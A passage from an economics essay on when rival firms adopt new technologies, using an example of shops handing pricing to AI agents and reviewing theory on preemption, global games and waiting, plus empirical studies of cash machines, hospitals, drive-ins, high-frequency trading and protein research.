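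A firm whose upgrade is still far off can earn the same profit sooner by announcing a false date. In Levy's model this works only on buyers who expect the truth, and when the date passes without the upgrade, they trust the firm's next announcement less. In its long case against IBM, the US government accused the company of announcing new computers while they were still early in development. In the 1990s, opponents of a settlement with Microsoft asked a court to order an investigation of that company's announcements. The Justice Department's position was that an announcement breaks antitrust law only if the firm knows it is false and it helps the firm gain, keep or use market power.

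A seller of pricing agents can also make claims about the buyers' rivals. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other shop will hand over its pricing to an agent. A salesman tells her that it is about to sign a contract. She believes he would certainly say this if it were true, and would say it one time in four if it were false. The chance that he is right is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 31 per cent. She thinks he is probably wrong, but 31 per cent is above her threshold of one quarter, so she buys. If he tells the other owner the same thing and that owner reasons the same way, both claims come true.

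The seller could also offer a refund instead of persuading the owners. If he promises each owner 1.5 in any year when her rival has no agent, an owner who hands over alone earns 10.5 instead of 9. Handing over is then better whatever the rival does, so both owners buy and the seller never has to pay the refund. The offer removes the better equilibrium, and each owner earns 7 instead of 10. It would fail if one owner stubbornly refused to buy, since the seller would then owe the other 1.5 every year.

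The owners could try to reassure each other, but talk helps them less than it helps the seller. An owner wants her rival to keep his manager whatever she plans to do herself. If he does, her earnings rise from 4 to 10 if she keeps hers, and from 7 to 9 if she hands over. She therefore has a reason to promise to keep her manager even if she plans to hand over, so he learns little about her plans from the promise.

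When several sellers compete, the one buyers expect to win already has an advantage. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer describe competition between incompatible networks as unstable at first and sensitive to offers and chance events, until the market tips to one seller and new sellers find it hard to enter. They write that this "expectational" advantage, like an installed base, gives a dominant firm a reason to prefer incompatibility.

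### What each owner believes about the other's beliefs

Left to themselves, the two owners might both keep their managers or both hand over. Nothing so far determines which, even though each would prefer the 10 they earn when both keep their managers, and each knows that the other would too.

Carlsson and van Damme (1993) give a reason to doubt this in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. They study what they call global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small error of her own. In a game with two players and two choices, only one of the two equilibria survives as the errors shrink to nothing, and it is not always the one that both players prefer.

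Suppose that in the headphone shop example an agent brings its owner an extra profit $x$, whatever the other shop does, perhaps by saving the manager's time. Each shop earns $7 + x$ if both hand over, and a lone adopter earns $9 + x$. The original table is the case where $x$ is 0. The gain from handing over is $x - 1 + 4p$. If $x$ is above 1, an owner should hand over even if she is sure that her rival will not. If $x$ is below −3, she should keep her manager even if she is sure that her rival will hand over. In between, she should do what she expects him to do.

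Neither owner knows $x$. Each makes her own estimate, which may be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error equally likely. Before estimating, she had no reason to think any value of $x$ more likely than another.

An owner whose estimate is above 1 hands over, whatever she thinks her rival will do. An owner whose estimate is 0.9 would keep her manager if she were sure that her rival would keep his. But there is about a 12 per cent chance that his estimate is above 1, in which case he will certainly hand over. Her expected gain from handing over is therefore at least −0.1 + 4 × 0.125, or 0.4, so she hands over too. The same calculation applies to every estimate down to 0.85. Since both owners know that anyone with an estimate above 0.85 will hand over, an owner with an estimate of 0.75 will too, and in this second round the limit falls to 0.73.

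The limit keeps falling until it reaches −1. An owner whose estimate is exactly at the limit thinks her rival's is equally likely to be above or below it, so she puts the chance $p$ that he hands over at one half. Her gain is then $x + 1$, which is positive as long as $x$ is above −1. The same reasoning can start from the other end, with owners whose estimates are below −3 and who certainly keep their managers. It also stops at −1.

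| Extra profit from the agent | Best choice for an owner | What both owners do | What each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −3 | keep people, whatever the rival does | keep people | 10 |
| −3 to −1 | match the rival | keep people | 10 |
| −1 to 1 | match the rival | hand over | 6 to 8 |
| 1 to 3 | hand over, whatever the rival does | hand over | 8 to 10 |
| above 3 | hand over, whatever the rival does | hand over | more than 10 |

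The third row shows the original game, with an extra profit of 0. Both owners hand over and earn 7, although both have good reason to think that they could earn 10. Carlsson and van Damme's general result is that the surviving equilibrium is the one John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had called risk dominant. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as roughly the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either thing. Against such a rival, handing over earns an average of 8 (from 7 and 9), and keeping people earns an average of 7 (from 4 and 10). If a lone adopter earned less than 7 instead of 9, keeping people would be the better choice by this test.

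An owner whose estimate is 0 knows that the extra profit is nowhere near 1 and that her rival's estimate is at most 0.2. But if it is 0.2, he must allow that hers could be 0.4, and that she in turn allows that his could be 0.6. After five such steps, an imagined owner has an estimate of 1, at which handing over pays whatever the rival does. Neither owner holds that estimate, but it matters because neither can be sure that the other is sure, and so on, that handing over alone is a mistake.

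Real owners don't reason through dozens of steps, and the result does not require them to. If they have learned from experience to hand over whenever an agent looks better than −1, neither has a reason to change. But the result does require each owner to have information that the other lacks. If both relied only on the same published test of the agent, each would know exactly what the other had read, the chain of reasoning would never start, and both equilibria would be possible again.

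### How much such a model can predict

The table with two equilibria fits whether both shops keep their managers or both hand over. A theory explains very little if it attributes every outcome to expectations and then infers the expectations from the outcome. Levy's model has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it has infinitely many equilibria, one for each pattern of buyers' expectations over time. He chose one that seemed reasonable and did not model how buyers form their expectations.

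Global games are one response, since they replace the two outcomes with a single one that depends on the payoffs. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the method in 1998 to currency attacks, in which each speculator profits from selling only if enough others sell. *Coordinating business cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) uses global games to choose among the equilibria of an economy in which firms want to produce more when others do.

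The prediction is less reliable outside the case of two players with two choices. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that a single outcome still survives with any number of players and choices, but which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the errors. Nobody can measure the errors in shop owners' private estimates that precisely. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, which covers the opposite case, cites laboratory work by Heinemann and colleagues (2009) and others as strong support for the method, although experimenters set every payoff in a laboratory.

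The prediction also depends on how quickly a rival can respond. The table describes owners who choose once, without seeing each other's choice. Suppose instead that an owner who waits can see her rival's agent and install her own after a month. If her rival hands over first, she then loses only 0.25 over the first year, because she earns 4 for one month and 7 for the other eleven. Handing over alone becomes much worse, because the rival soon follows and she earns about 7.2 instead of 10. She should now hand over only if she thinks her rival is more than 92 per cent likely to do so this month. If a response takes six months, the threshold is 57 per cent. It falls below one half, where risk dominance again favours handing over, only if a response takes longer than about seven months. Expectations are therefore most likely to bring about adoption where owners cannot see what their rivals are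 doing, or where catching up is slow.

Even with two equilibria, the model rules out a stable outcome in which only one owner has an agent, because in the original table neither owner would want to stay in that position. The model also predicts that an owner close to her threshold should change her plans when her belief about her rival changes, while an owner in the prisoner's dilemma should not. Randomized experiments like the one with Italian firms can test for this difference.

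We can't tell from past profits whether a lone adopter would have earned 9 or 12. Each shop earns 7 in either case once both have agents, and neither owner was the only one with an agent for long enough to find out. Yet that number determines whether a promise between the owners would have kept the managers in place.

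## When do firms wait instead?

Fifteen years passed before a major American steelmaker adopted the basic oxygen furnace, and most of the industry switched only after 1968. The furnace's eventual spread suggests that it was profitable by 1980, but not that it would have been profitable for a steelmaker in 1950.

The race between the two headphone shops leaves out most reasons to wait. In that example, the owners knew what an agent would earn them, the agent became cheaper but never better, demand never changed, and each owner was sure that the other could adopt at any time. If any of these assumptions fails, an owner may do better to wait.

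### Collecting evidence first

In Jensen's 1982 model, as described by Hoppe, a firm does not know whether a technology will be profitable. Each period it receives a free signal, which is more likely to be favourable if the technology is good. The firm updates its belief, then compares adopting now with waiting one more period and making the best choice then. Jensen proved that the firm waits until its belief that the technology is good reaches a single threshold, then adopts.

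In a simplified version with invented numbers, connecting an agent costs a shop owner 10, which she cannot recover. A good agent brings profits worth 20 and a useless one brings nothing, so she breaks even if she is 50 per cent sure that it is good. Each year she reads a trade report, which is favourable three times in four if agents are good and one time in four if they are useless. If her starting belief is $g$, then after $n$ reports, $k$ of them favourable, her belief is

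$$p = \left[1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{k} 3^{\,n-k}\,\frac{1-g}{g}\right]^{-1}$$

Suppose she starts at 60 per cent. Adopting today is worth 0.6 × 20 − 10, or 2. If money a year from now is worth 0.9 of money today, waiting for the reports is worth 3.9, because she can stay out if they are bad. Her threshold is 81 per cent, far above the break-even point. One favourable report raises her to 82 per cent, and she buys. An unfavourable one lowers her to 33 per cent, and she waits for better reports.

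Because the reports are free and keep coming, she will eventually buy a good agent. In this example, she also has a one in three chance of buying a useless one. McCardle showed in 1985 that when information costs money, the firm has a second, lower threshold at which it stops looking and permanently rejects a technology that may be worth having.

A firm that adopts late may be well informed. In later work, Jensen found that a firm that is better at gathering and judging information demands more evidence and tends to adopt later. Similarly, Weiss (1994), whose study Hoppe reviews, found that among makers of printed circuit boards considering a new way of mounting components, those with more skill and knowledge were less inclined to adopt early.

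### Letting the other shop go first

A firm's best evidence about a technology may come from another firm that already uses it. Mariotti (1992) studied firms that learn a technology's true quality as soon as one of them adopts it. Each firm then wants another to adopt it first, but waiting delays any profit.

Suppose that the two owners do not compete for customers, and that both are 60 per cent sure that agents are good. Going first is worth 2, as before. Following a year later is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10, or 5.4, because the follower pays only if the agent works. If each owner adopts in any given year with probability $q$, waiting is worth 5.4 when the other adopts and 1.8 when she does not. An owner is indifferent between adopting and waiting when

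$$5.4q + 1.8(1-q) = 2,$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.056. On average more than eight years pass before either shop adopts, although adopting would have paid from the first day. In Mariotti's own equilibrium there is some chance that nobody ever adopts.

Firms competing for the same customers have reasons both to hurry and to wait. Hoppe modeled both incentives, assuming that an innovation is good with a known probability and that the first adoption reveals whether it is good. In the headphone race with its original numbers, suppose that an agent that works changes profits as before and one that fails changes nothing.

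| Chance that the agent works | First adoption | First adopter earns | Other shop earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | year 5.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 75 per cent | year 8.7 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| 40 per cent | year 39.1 | 40.04 | 40.06 |

At a 40 per cent chance of success, there is no date at which an owner would rather lead than follow, so there is no race to adopt first. Both owners end up better off with a doubtful agent than with a certain one, because with a certain one they spend too much on being first. In this example, the change comes abruptly at about 57 per cent. Just above that, one shop adopts in year 12.9 and each earns 39.0, while just below it both can wait until year 35.6 and earn slightly more than 40. Hoppe found that such a jump occurs in general, so a small fall in a technology's chance of success can raise both firms' profits.

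### Waiting for a better version

In *Better Late Than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) considered a product that keeps improving until a firm puts it on the market. Two firms can each enter the market once. Customers' willingness to pay for quality ranges from $a$ to $b$. Once both products are on sale and their quality differs by $d$, the better one earns $\left(\frac{2b-a}{3}\right)^2 d$ a year and the worse one $\left(\frac{b-2a}{3}\right)^2 d$. If $b = 4a$, the better product earns about twelve times as much.

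Both firms earn more when their products differ more, because they then compete less on price. Dutta and colleagues therefore found two kinds of outcome, the familiar race and what they call a maturation equilibrium. In a maturation equilibrium, one firm enters early with a basic product and has the market to itself for some years, while the other keeps developing its product and eventually earns more. In their example, this happens only if customers' tastes are diverse enough.

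Hoppe later re-examined this model with Lehmann-Grube, and their result limits the argument. When quality improves at no cost to the firms, the early years alone in the market are always worth more than a better product, so the firms race. A late-mover advantage appears only if firms must spend heavily on research while they wait. Hoppe cites the American market for anti-ulcer drugs as evidence that late entrants can succeed through quality. Berndt and colleagues attributed a second mover's advantage in that market partly to its better product.

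A firm that buys its technology can also gain by skipping a version. Balcer and Lippman showed in 1984 that the announcement of a new discovery can delay adoption of technology already on sale. According to Marseguerra and Cortelezzi's *Strategic Investment Timing Under Profit Complementarities* (2010), Huisman and Kort found in 2004 that the prospect of a much better technology can turn a race into a waiting game. The first mover then takes the current technology and the second waits for the next one.

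Doraszelski, whose model separates an invention from its later improvement, suggested that American steelmakers may have long delayed adopting the furnace because they were waiting for it to be advanced enough. The dates fit his account, but they would also fit steelmakers who were collecting evidence or waiting for another firm to go first. Choosing between these explanations would take evidence of what the steelmakers knew about the furnace, and when.

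### Waiting while demand is uncertain

Uncertainty can make waiting valuable even if the firm learns nothing about the technology. If demand may rise or fall, a firm that waits can invest after a rise and save its money after a fall. Economists call this a real option, after the financial option to buy a share later at a fixed price. A rival can make the option worthless by investing first, so competition might lead every firm to invest as soon as it would break even.

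*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) showed that competition need not make firms invest early. In the model, two firms can each start a research project aimed at the same patent, whose value moves unpredictably. Each active project has a constant chance of success per year, and the first firm to succeed gets the patent. The table uses Weeds's formulas to show the patent value at which firms start, as a multiple of the project's cost, assuming a discovery rate of 8 per cent a year, an interest rate of 4 per cent and no expected growth in the patent's value.

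| | Value varies by 20 per cent a year | Value varies by 50 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| A single firm breaks even | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A single firm starts | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| In a race, the leader starts | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| In a race, the follower starts | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Both wait and start together | not an equilibrium | 12.3 |

In the calmer market, the fear of coming second removes most of the value of waiting, and the leader starts when it expects to do little better than break even. In the more volatile market, the firms may still race, but they may instead both wait longer than a firm with no rival would. Each holds back because starting would provoke the other to start too. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away and the sprint begins.

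She expects firms to settle on waiting where possible, since both gain from it. Like the shops that could adopt together in year 30.0, each firm must trust that the other sees things the same way. The two would do best by planning jointly, starting one project when the patent was worth 8.2 times the cost and the other when it was worth 20 times.

According to Marseguerra and Cortelezzi, Mason and Weeds found that more uncertainty can lead the first firm to invest earlier rather than later. This is probably because a hesitant follower leaves the leader without competition for longer. Steg (2015) points out in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* that two firms waiting for very high demand may still race to invest if demand falls back to a level at which being first is profitable.

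Results also change when firms invest more than once. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms that repeatedly add capacity in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, or grows at close to the interest rate, the only equilibrium is for both to invest together at the date that is best for society. In many other realistic cases, the paper finds that the race to invest first uses up none of the gains, which casts doubt on models where each firm invests only once.

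### Doubts about the rival

In the headphone shops' race, the first adoption came as early as year 5.1 because each owner was certain the other would otherwise move first. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, removed that certainty. In his model a firm is either an innovator, which can adopt first, or an imitator, which lacks the equipment and skills to go first but can copy a rival that has already adopted. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's.

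Suppose every innovator were certain to adopt in year 5.1. If one owner did not adopt then, the other would conclude that her rival was an imitator and that she could safely wait for her own best date, year 12.0. An innovator would therefore have a reason to delay, since doing so would stop her rival from hurrying. Certain adoption in year 5.1 therefore cannot be an equilibrium. Innovators all wait for a time and then adopt at random moments, and any innovator has adopted by year 12.0.

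The gain from waiting grows with the doubt. In the headphone example, if each owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is an imitator, neither adopts before year 5.5, and an innovator expects to earn 36.4 instead of 35. At 25 per cent, neither adopts before year 6.1, and she expects 38.0. Hendricks stresses that some gains from delay remain however small the doubt, but his equilibrium approaches the full race as the doubt shrinks. In this example, a 1 per cent doubt adds only 0.2 to an innovator's expected earnings.

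People do hold back in laboratory experiments. McKelvey and Palfrey had participants play the centipede game, in which players take turns and either can end the game on their turn by taking the larger share of the money. Strict reasoning implies that the first player ends the game immediately, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. A model in which players believed their opponent might be an altruist who never ends the game explained the data very well. The participants played for modest sums, however, and may be more trusting than firms.

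Hendricks also allowed for a small chance that the technology fails. If being first is worth a lot, the race hardly changes. If being first is worth little, and a failed technology would cost the first adopter more than it earned, each innovator tries to persuade the other to go first, and both wait too long.

Firms may also be unable to see how far a rival has got. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, modelled two firms whose research improves in secret until one patents its result. Each firm sets a standard for how good its result must be before it patents, and lowers it over time because a rival that has been working longer is more likely to be nearly ready. If the firms could see each other's progress, the standard would drop at once, since each would know when the other was close. The race therefore lasts longer, on average, when progress is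 secret.

This is compatible with the finding that expectations do most to bring about adoption where owners cannot see what their rivals are doing, because different things are hidden in each case. In the earlier game an owner could not see whether her rival had adopted, so she could not wait and respond. Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms see at once when a rival patents, and only its preparations are hidden. An owner has the most room to wait when she can watch her rival's website but not its trial runs.

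### Falling prices and AI agents

In the headphone example the cost of adoption falls by about 10 per cent a year. Model prices have fallen much faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten a year overall. The factor is almost 32 for stronger models and about 1.7 for the weakest. An owner who can make do with today's performance next year therefore seems to have a strong reason to wait. That reason does not apply to an owner who always wants the best model, because *The Price of Progress* also finds that frontier performance requires higher and higher spending.

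Such estimates depend on how researchers measure price. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) collects list prices for 3,208 models from February 2024 to August 2026. It calculates the price of a task by multiplying a model's list price by the number of tokens (the pieces of text that suppliers charge for) the model needs. For 66 per cent of these observations, the token count comes from a later measurement.

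The choice of model can matter more than waiting a year. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares agents on the same data tasks at list prices from October 2026. A basic run cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, about 150 times less. The comparison does not hold quality equal, so a firm would need to test the cheaper model before treating it as a substitute.

Suppose an agent would save a shop 4 a year, but the model behind it costs 10 a year to run. If that cost falls fivefold a year, it drops below 4 in about seven months. If it falls by a factor of 1.7 a year, that takes about 21 months. A faster fall gives the owner a better reason not to adopt today, but it also shortens her wait.

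Once the running cost is below 4, an owner who pays by the month has no reason to wait for it to fall further, because she can adopt now and still get the lower price later, unless her contract fixes what she pays. She may still have reason to wait if the one-off cost of setting up the agent is falling, but list prices don't include that cost, so they can't be used to tell whether it is.

Renting also weakens some other reasons to wait. An owner can try an agent for a month and let it only suggest prices, which gives her the kind of evidence that Jensen's firm waits for. She would learn less by letting her rival adopt first, because she can see its prices but not whether its agent is profitable. Suppliers bear the cost of improving agents, and Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube found a race in that case. An early subscriber may also receive later versions without buying again, unlike Dutta and colleagues'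 early entrant, which is left with its first product.

Any shop can subscribe, so it is hard to believe that a rival cannot adopt first. Hendricks's kind of doubt therefore gives little protection. Secrecy may give more, because a shop can test an agent without anyone outside knowing.

A firm has more reason to wait before handing a decision over to an agent than before trying one. An owner who tries an agent can cancel the subscription next month. But if she lets go of the manager who knew which suppliers would bargain and which customers would wait for a sale, she may not be able to get that knowledge back.

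## Did firms adopt earlier technologies to forestall their rivals?

If two banks in a town install cash machines within a year of each other, the dates alone cannot show why. The later bank may have been responding to the earlier one, both may have responded to the same price cut, or both may have hurried because each expected the other to install machines.

Preemption is especially hard to detect because it mostly affects the first adopter. In the headphone shops' race, it brought the first adoption forward by almost seven years but left the follower's date unchanged. Researchers who test whether firms adopt sooner after a rival has adopted are therefore studying mainly followers.

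A threat of entry that is never carried out also leaves no record. Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024), in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, point out that researchers cannot easily tell a market where an early entrant deterred its rivals from one where no rival was interested. Hoppe's 2002 review of the evidence found few studies explicitly linked to the models of racing and waiting.

### Cash machines

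Timothy Hannan and John McDowell studied American banks' adoption of cash machines in the 1980s. They estimated how a bank's chance of installing its first machines in the next period varied with its circumstances. In *The Determinants of Technology Adoption* (1984), they found that larger banks and banks in local markets dominated by a few firms were more likely to adopt.

Hannan and McDowell (1987) found that a bank became more likely to adopt cash machines once its rivals had. Banks had some reason for concern, because *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure* (Hannan and McDowell, 1990) found that the machines drew some customers away from competitors. Local markets became more concentrated where large banks adopted them, and tended to become less concentrated where small banks did.

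These results are consistent with banks simply reacting to rivals, buying their own machines after customers leave for a rival's. They are also consistent with a shared cause, such as a change in regulation. The 1984 study found that regulation influenced the decision to adopt, and neighbouring banks often have the same regulator. If a rule changed and one bank installed its machines a few months before another, the earlier installation would seem to have prompted the later one.

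A bank can also have reason to adopt cash machines early without considering its rivals. A cash machine network is worth more to customers when it has more locations, so a bank with many branches gains more from it. Saloner and Shepard, in *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects*, found that banks with more branches adopted earlier.

Other researchers looked for the effects that racing models predict. A stock effect means that the gain from adopting falls as more rivals adopt. An order effect means that early adopters gain more than late ones, which gives firms a reason to race. Gourlay and Pentecost followed British financial firms' adoption of cash machines from 1972 to 1997 and found little evidence of stock effects. Learning, firm size and expectations about prices mattered more. Hoppe reports that Karshenas and Stoneman (1993) found little evidence of either effect among British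 firms buying computer-controlled machine tools. Many of those firms sold different products to different customers, so most may have had little reason to care who else bought the tools.

### Newspaper presses and hospital equipment

A better comparison is between firms that have a rival and similar firms that do not. Genesove (1999), as described by Hoppe, studied American daily newspapers deciding whether to switch to offset presses in the 1960s. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt than it would otherwise have been. Hoppe counts this as evidence of preemption, since a survivor has no rival left to forestall. But a town that has just lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest in a new press.

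Schmidt-Dengler's model of American hospitals buying MRI scanners uses differences between hospitals in adoption dates, local competition and local demand to separate preemption from business stealing, the effect of hospitals taking one another's patients.

The headphone shops illustrate this separation. A single owner of both shops would install an agent in only one of them, in year 13.9, because a second agent would lower the shops' combined profit. Two separate owners who fix their dates at the start adopt in years 12.0 and 23.0. Business stealing accounts for the difference, since each owner ignores the other's losses. When the owners can react to each other, preemption moves the first adoption from year 12.0 to year 5.1.

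In the headphone example, preemption moves the first adoption much further than business stealing does. Schmidt-Dengler found the opposite for hospitals, where competition substantially changed adoption dates and profits, mostly through business stealing. Preemption accounted for a "significant but small share". Simulations in *The Welfare Consequences of Free Entry in Vertical Relationships* suggest that business stealing led Japan's medical institutions to buy too many scanners, as each took patients from the others.

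Schmidt-Dengler's division depends on his assumption that hospitals choose dates to maximise profit, but they may have other aims. Teplensky, Pauly and colleagues (1995), in *Hospital adoption of medical technology*, found that the wish to be a technological leader was among the main influences on whether hospitals bought MRI scanners. A hospital that values being first for its own sake will adopt early even if no neighbour threatens its income, and a model based on profits may attribute its early adoption to the wrong cause.

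In *Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, Lin (2023) found that American hospitals' adoptions of electronic medical records were strategic complements. Because local conditions can affect every hospital in an area, she used instruments, factors that influence whether a rival adopts but should not otherwise affect the hospital's own decision. She then estimated a model in which hospitals also choose when to adopt. A hospital could earn more by choosing the vendor that already dominated its area.

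Self-fulfilling adoption requires this complementarity, which the studies of cash machines could not establish so directly. But complementarity alone does not show that expectations drove the decisions, because a hospital could have waited to see which vendor its neighbours chose and then bought the same system. The result also depends on the instruments, since a factor that affected both a hospital's own costs and its rival's would make the two decisions look more closely linked than they were.

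### Drive-in theatres

Gil and colleagues studied drive-in theatres, outdoor cinemas where people watch from their cars, and looked for a pattern that should result from preemption but not from shared news. Drive-ins spread across the United States from 1945 to 1957, while their equipment became cheaper and more films became available.

In an invented example, two owners are considering opening a drive-in in the same town. Opening costs 10 now or 6 in a few years, and a drive-in would earn almost nothing before then.

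| Town | A lone theatre later earns | Each of two theatres later earns | Result of opening early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 3 | a loss, and opening later also loses money |
| Medium | 12 | 5 | the rival stays out, leaving a profit of 2 |
| Large | 25 | 10 | the rival opens later anyway, leaving no profit |

In the medium town, an owner who opens early can keep the other out, because a second theatre would earn 5 and cost 6. In the large town, a second theatre is profitable whatever the first owner does, so each owner does better to wait, pay 6 and make a profit of 4. Early openings should therefore be most common in medium-sized markets. If owners did not try to forestall each other, early openings should become more common as markets grew.

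Population is a poor measure of market size here because it also affects the price of land and labour. Gil and colleagues instead counted the days with a maximum temperature between 25 and 35 degrees Celsius in 2,713 counties. Rain and cold closed drive-ins, so a drive-in could earn money on more nights in a county with more warm days. About 15 per cent of these counties had a drive-in before 1950, and 74 per cent had one by 1957.

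Among the 1,996 counties that ever had a drive-in, the chance of an opening before 1950 rose with the share of warm days until that share reached about 47 per cent, then fell. When these counties are split into five equal groups by warmth, the warmest group was less likely to have an early drive-in than the next warmest. If there were no such reversal, a pattern this strong would arise by chance 4.5 per cent of the time (the p-value). For the number of years until the first opening, the p-value was 0.069, and the reversal was not significant in another test of the same measure.

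The hottest counties might have differed in other ways, such as being poorer, so the researchers controlled for income, population, car ownership and other characteristics. They also found that the number of theatres at the end of the period was not lower in the warmest counties, as it should have been if extreme heat had made drive-ins less profitable. This supports using warm days as a measure of market size, but it cannot rule out every difference that mattered only in the early years.

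To measure the effect, they estimated a model of when owners open theatres, then recalculated it for owners who had to fix their plans at the start and could not influence one another by opening early. Reinganum's firms and Fudenberg and Tirole's differ in the same way. The published version estimates that preemption increased early openings by up to 40 per cent in medium-sized markets (50 per cent in a 2021 draft). Preemption raised spending on opening theatres by 5 per cent and lowered the firms' expected value by 1 per cent. In the drafts, it left the long-run number of theatres almost unchanged.

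The model fits the earliest years badly. The 2024 version predicts 0.085 theatres per county by the end of 1947, but the actual figure was 0.015. The model also assumes that the technology improved at the same rate everywhere. Gil and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that equipment makers and film distributors served the whole country, but if some regions had better access to films, the model's estimate of preemption would include some of the effect of that difference.

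Studies of other industries have also found preemption. *The timing and location of entry in growing markets* (Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2024) models firms that choose both when and where to open. The threat of preemption makes them open too early, which uses up some of the profit, and data on petrol stations, restaurants and hotels in isolated markets agreed with the model. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) studies makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. It separates the incentive to preempt rivals from the disincentive to launch a product that takes sales from a firm's existing one. The version published in 2017 found that established makers had strong reasons to preempt but were still slow to innovate, mainly because of those lost sales.

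### The race for speed in electronic trading

Drive-in owners raced over years, but traders on electronic exchanges race over thousandths of a second, which is too fast for people, so firms must leave the decisions to machines. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) traced this race to the rules exchanges use to process orders.

They studied two products that track the same index of American shares, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price moves in Chicago, offers to buy or sell in New York are briefly out of date. The firm that posted such an offer sends a message to cancel it, while other firms send orders to trade at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If ten equally fast firms are racing, including the one that posted the offer, that firm loses nine times in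 ten.

Budish and colleagues measured how long these opportunities lasted. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per unit traded hardly changed. They estimated that the winners earned about 75 million dollars a year from this one pair of products. One company spent about 300 million dollars on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

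In their model, firms spend the whole prize on speed, much as the headphone shops spend the leader's advantage on adopting early. They call this a prisoner's dilemma because a trader would want to be fast even if its rivals stayed slow. Investors pay for the spending through less favourable prices.

They proposed that exchanges stop handling orders one by one, which makes speed valuable, and instead collect them for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. With that interval, a firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster gains only if news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which is one thousandth of the time. If several firms want to trade at an outdated price, they must outbid one another, so most of the gain goes to the firm that posted the offer.

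Exchanges have little reason to adopt this rule themselves. Budish later argued, with Lee and Shim, that exchanges earn money by selling faster connections and data, and would lose some of that income if speed mattered less.

The evidence on prices is strong because we can observe how briefly the opportunities last, but the evidence on why each firm bought its equipment is weaker. A trading firm knows within moments when it has lost a race, so many firms may have invested after losing money rather than in anticipation of it. The 2015 study also inferred most of the spending from the model, because firms do not publish what they pay for speed.

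### The race to publish

Scientists who determine protein structures race to publish first. The Protein Data Bank, which holds the structures, records how long they took to determine and provides objective measures of how well each one fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used it in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) to test whether fear of losing the race makes scientists finish too soon.

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who works longer gets a better structure but risks another team publishing first. Important proteins attract more teams, which increases this risk, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work. They estimated each protein's importance from what was known before anyone solved its structure. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster and at lower quality.

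To check whether important proteins are simply harder to work with, Hill and Stein compared university scientists with research groups whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The link between importance and haste was weaker in those groups, which suggests that the incentive to be first explains at least part of it. The groups also differed in other ways, including how they chose their proteins, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

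In a companion paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured the effects of losing a race to publish. A scooped team was 2.5 per cent less likely to publish, and its work received about a fifth fewer citations than the winner's. The structural biologists they surveyed expected being scooped to do more harm than it did. Like owners who overrate the advantage of moving first, these scientists may have hurried more than the actual stakes justified.

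### Preemption games in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can change the number of rivals and keep everything else the same. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) gave participants an investment whose value moved up and down at random. Each participant knew only their own cost of investing. The first to invest took the whole profit, and the others got nothing.

In theory, a participant with no rivals should wait until the value is well above the cost, while one with rivals should invest at a much smaller margin. Competition did drastically lower the value at which participants invested, and the participant with the lowest cost usually won. When there were rivals, changing how quickly or unpredictably the value moved made little difference, as the theory also predicted. The evidence was weaker for the prediction that participants with higher costs would accept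 smaller margins.

People in laboratory experiments sometimes invest too early even without rivals. In *Learning to Wait* (2009), Oprea, Friedman and Anderson had participants play alone. Participants invested close to the best moment when the optimal strategy required only a little patience, but too early when it required more, although they improved with practice. Researchers who don't also test people playing alone would wrongly attribute some of this impatience to rivals.

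Later experiments varied how quickly players could respond. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma for sixty seconds, with earnings building up throughout. When players could change their choice at any time, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent in most versions. When they could choose only eight times in the sixty seconds, cooperation was less than half as common, and when they could choose only once, it almost disappeared.

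Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, tested a timing game closer to the headphone shops that could wait together. Both players gained by delaying, but each also gained by entering slightly before the other. When they could act only at fixed intervals, they entered almost immediately. When the software paused the game after any entry so that the other player could respond without delay, they waited much longer. With ordinary human reaction times, they waited for a length of time between these two, and the slower the reactions, the earlier they entered.

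If the players had calculated strictly, even a short delay in responding would have destroyed the agreement to wait, as it did for the headphone shops. They were more patient than that, and their patience decreased gradually as responses became slower. A firm that can respond to a rival within days may therefore feel less pressure to move first than one that needs a year.

### Separating anticipation from reaction

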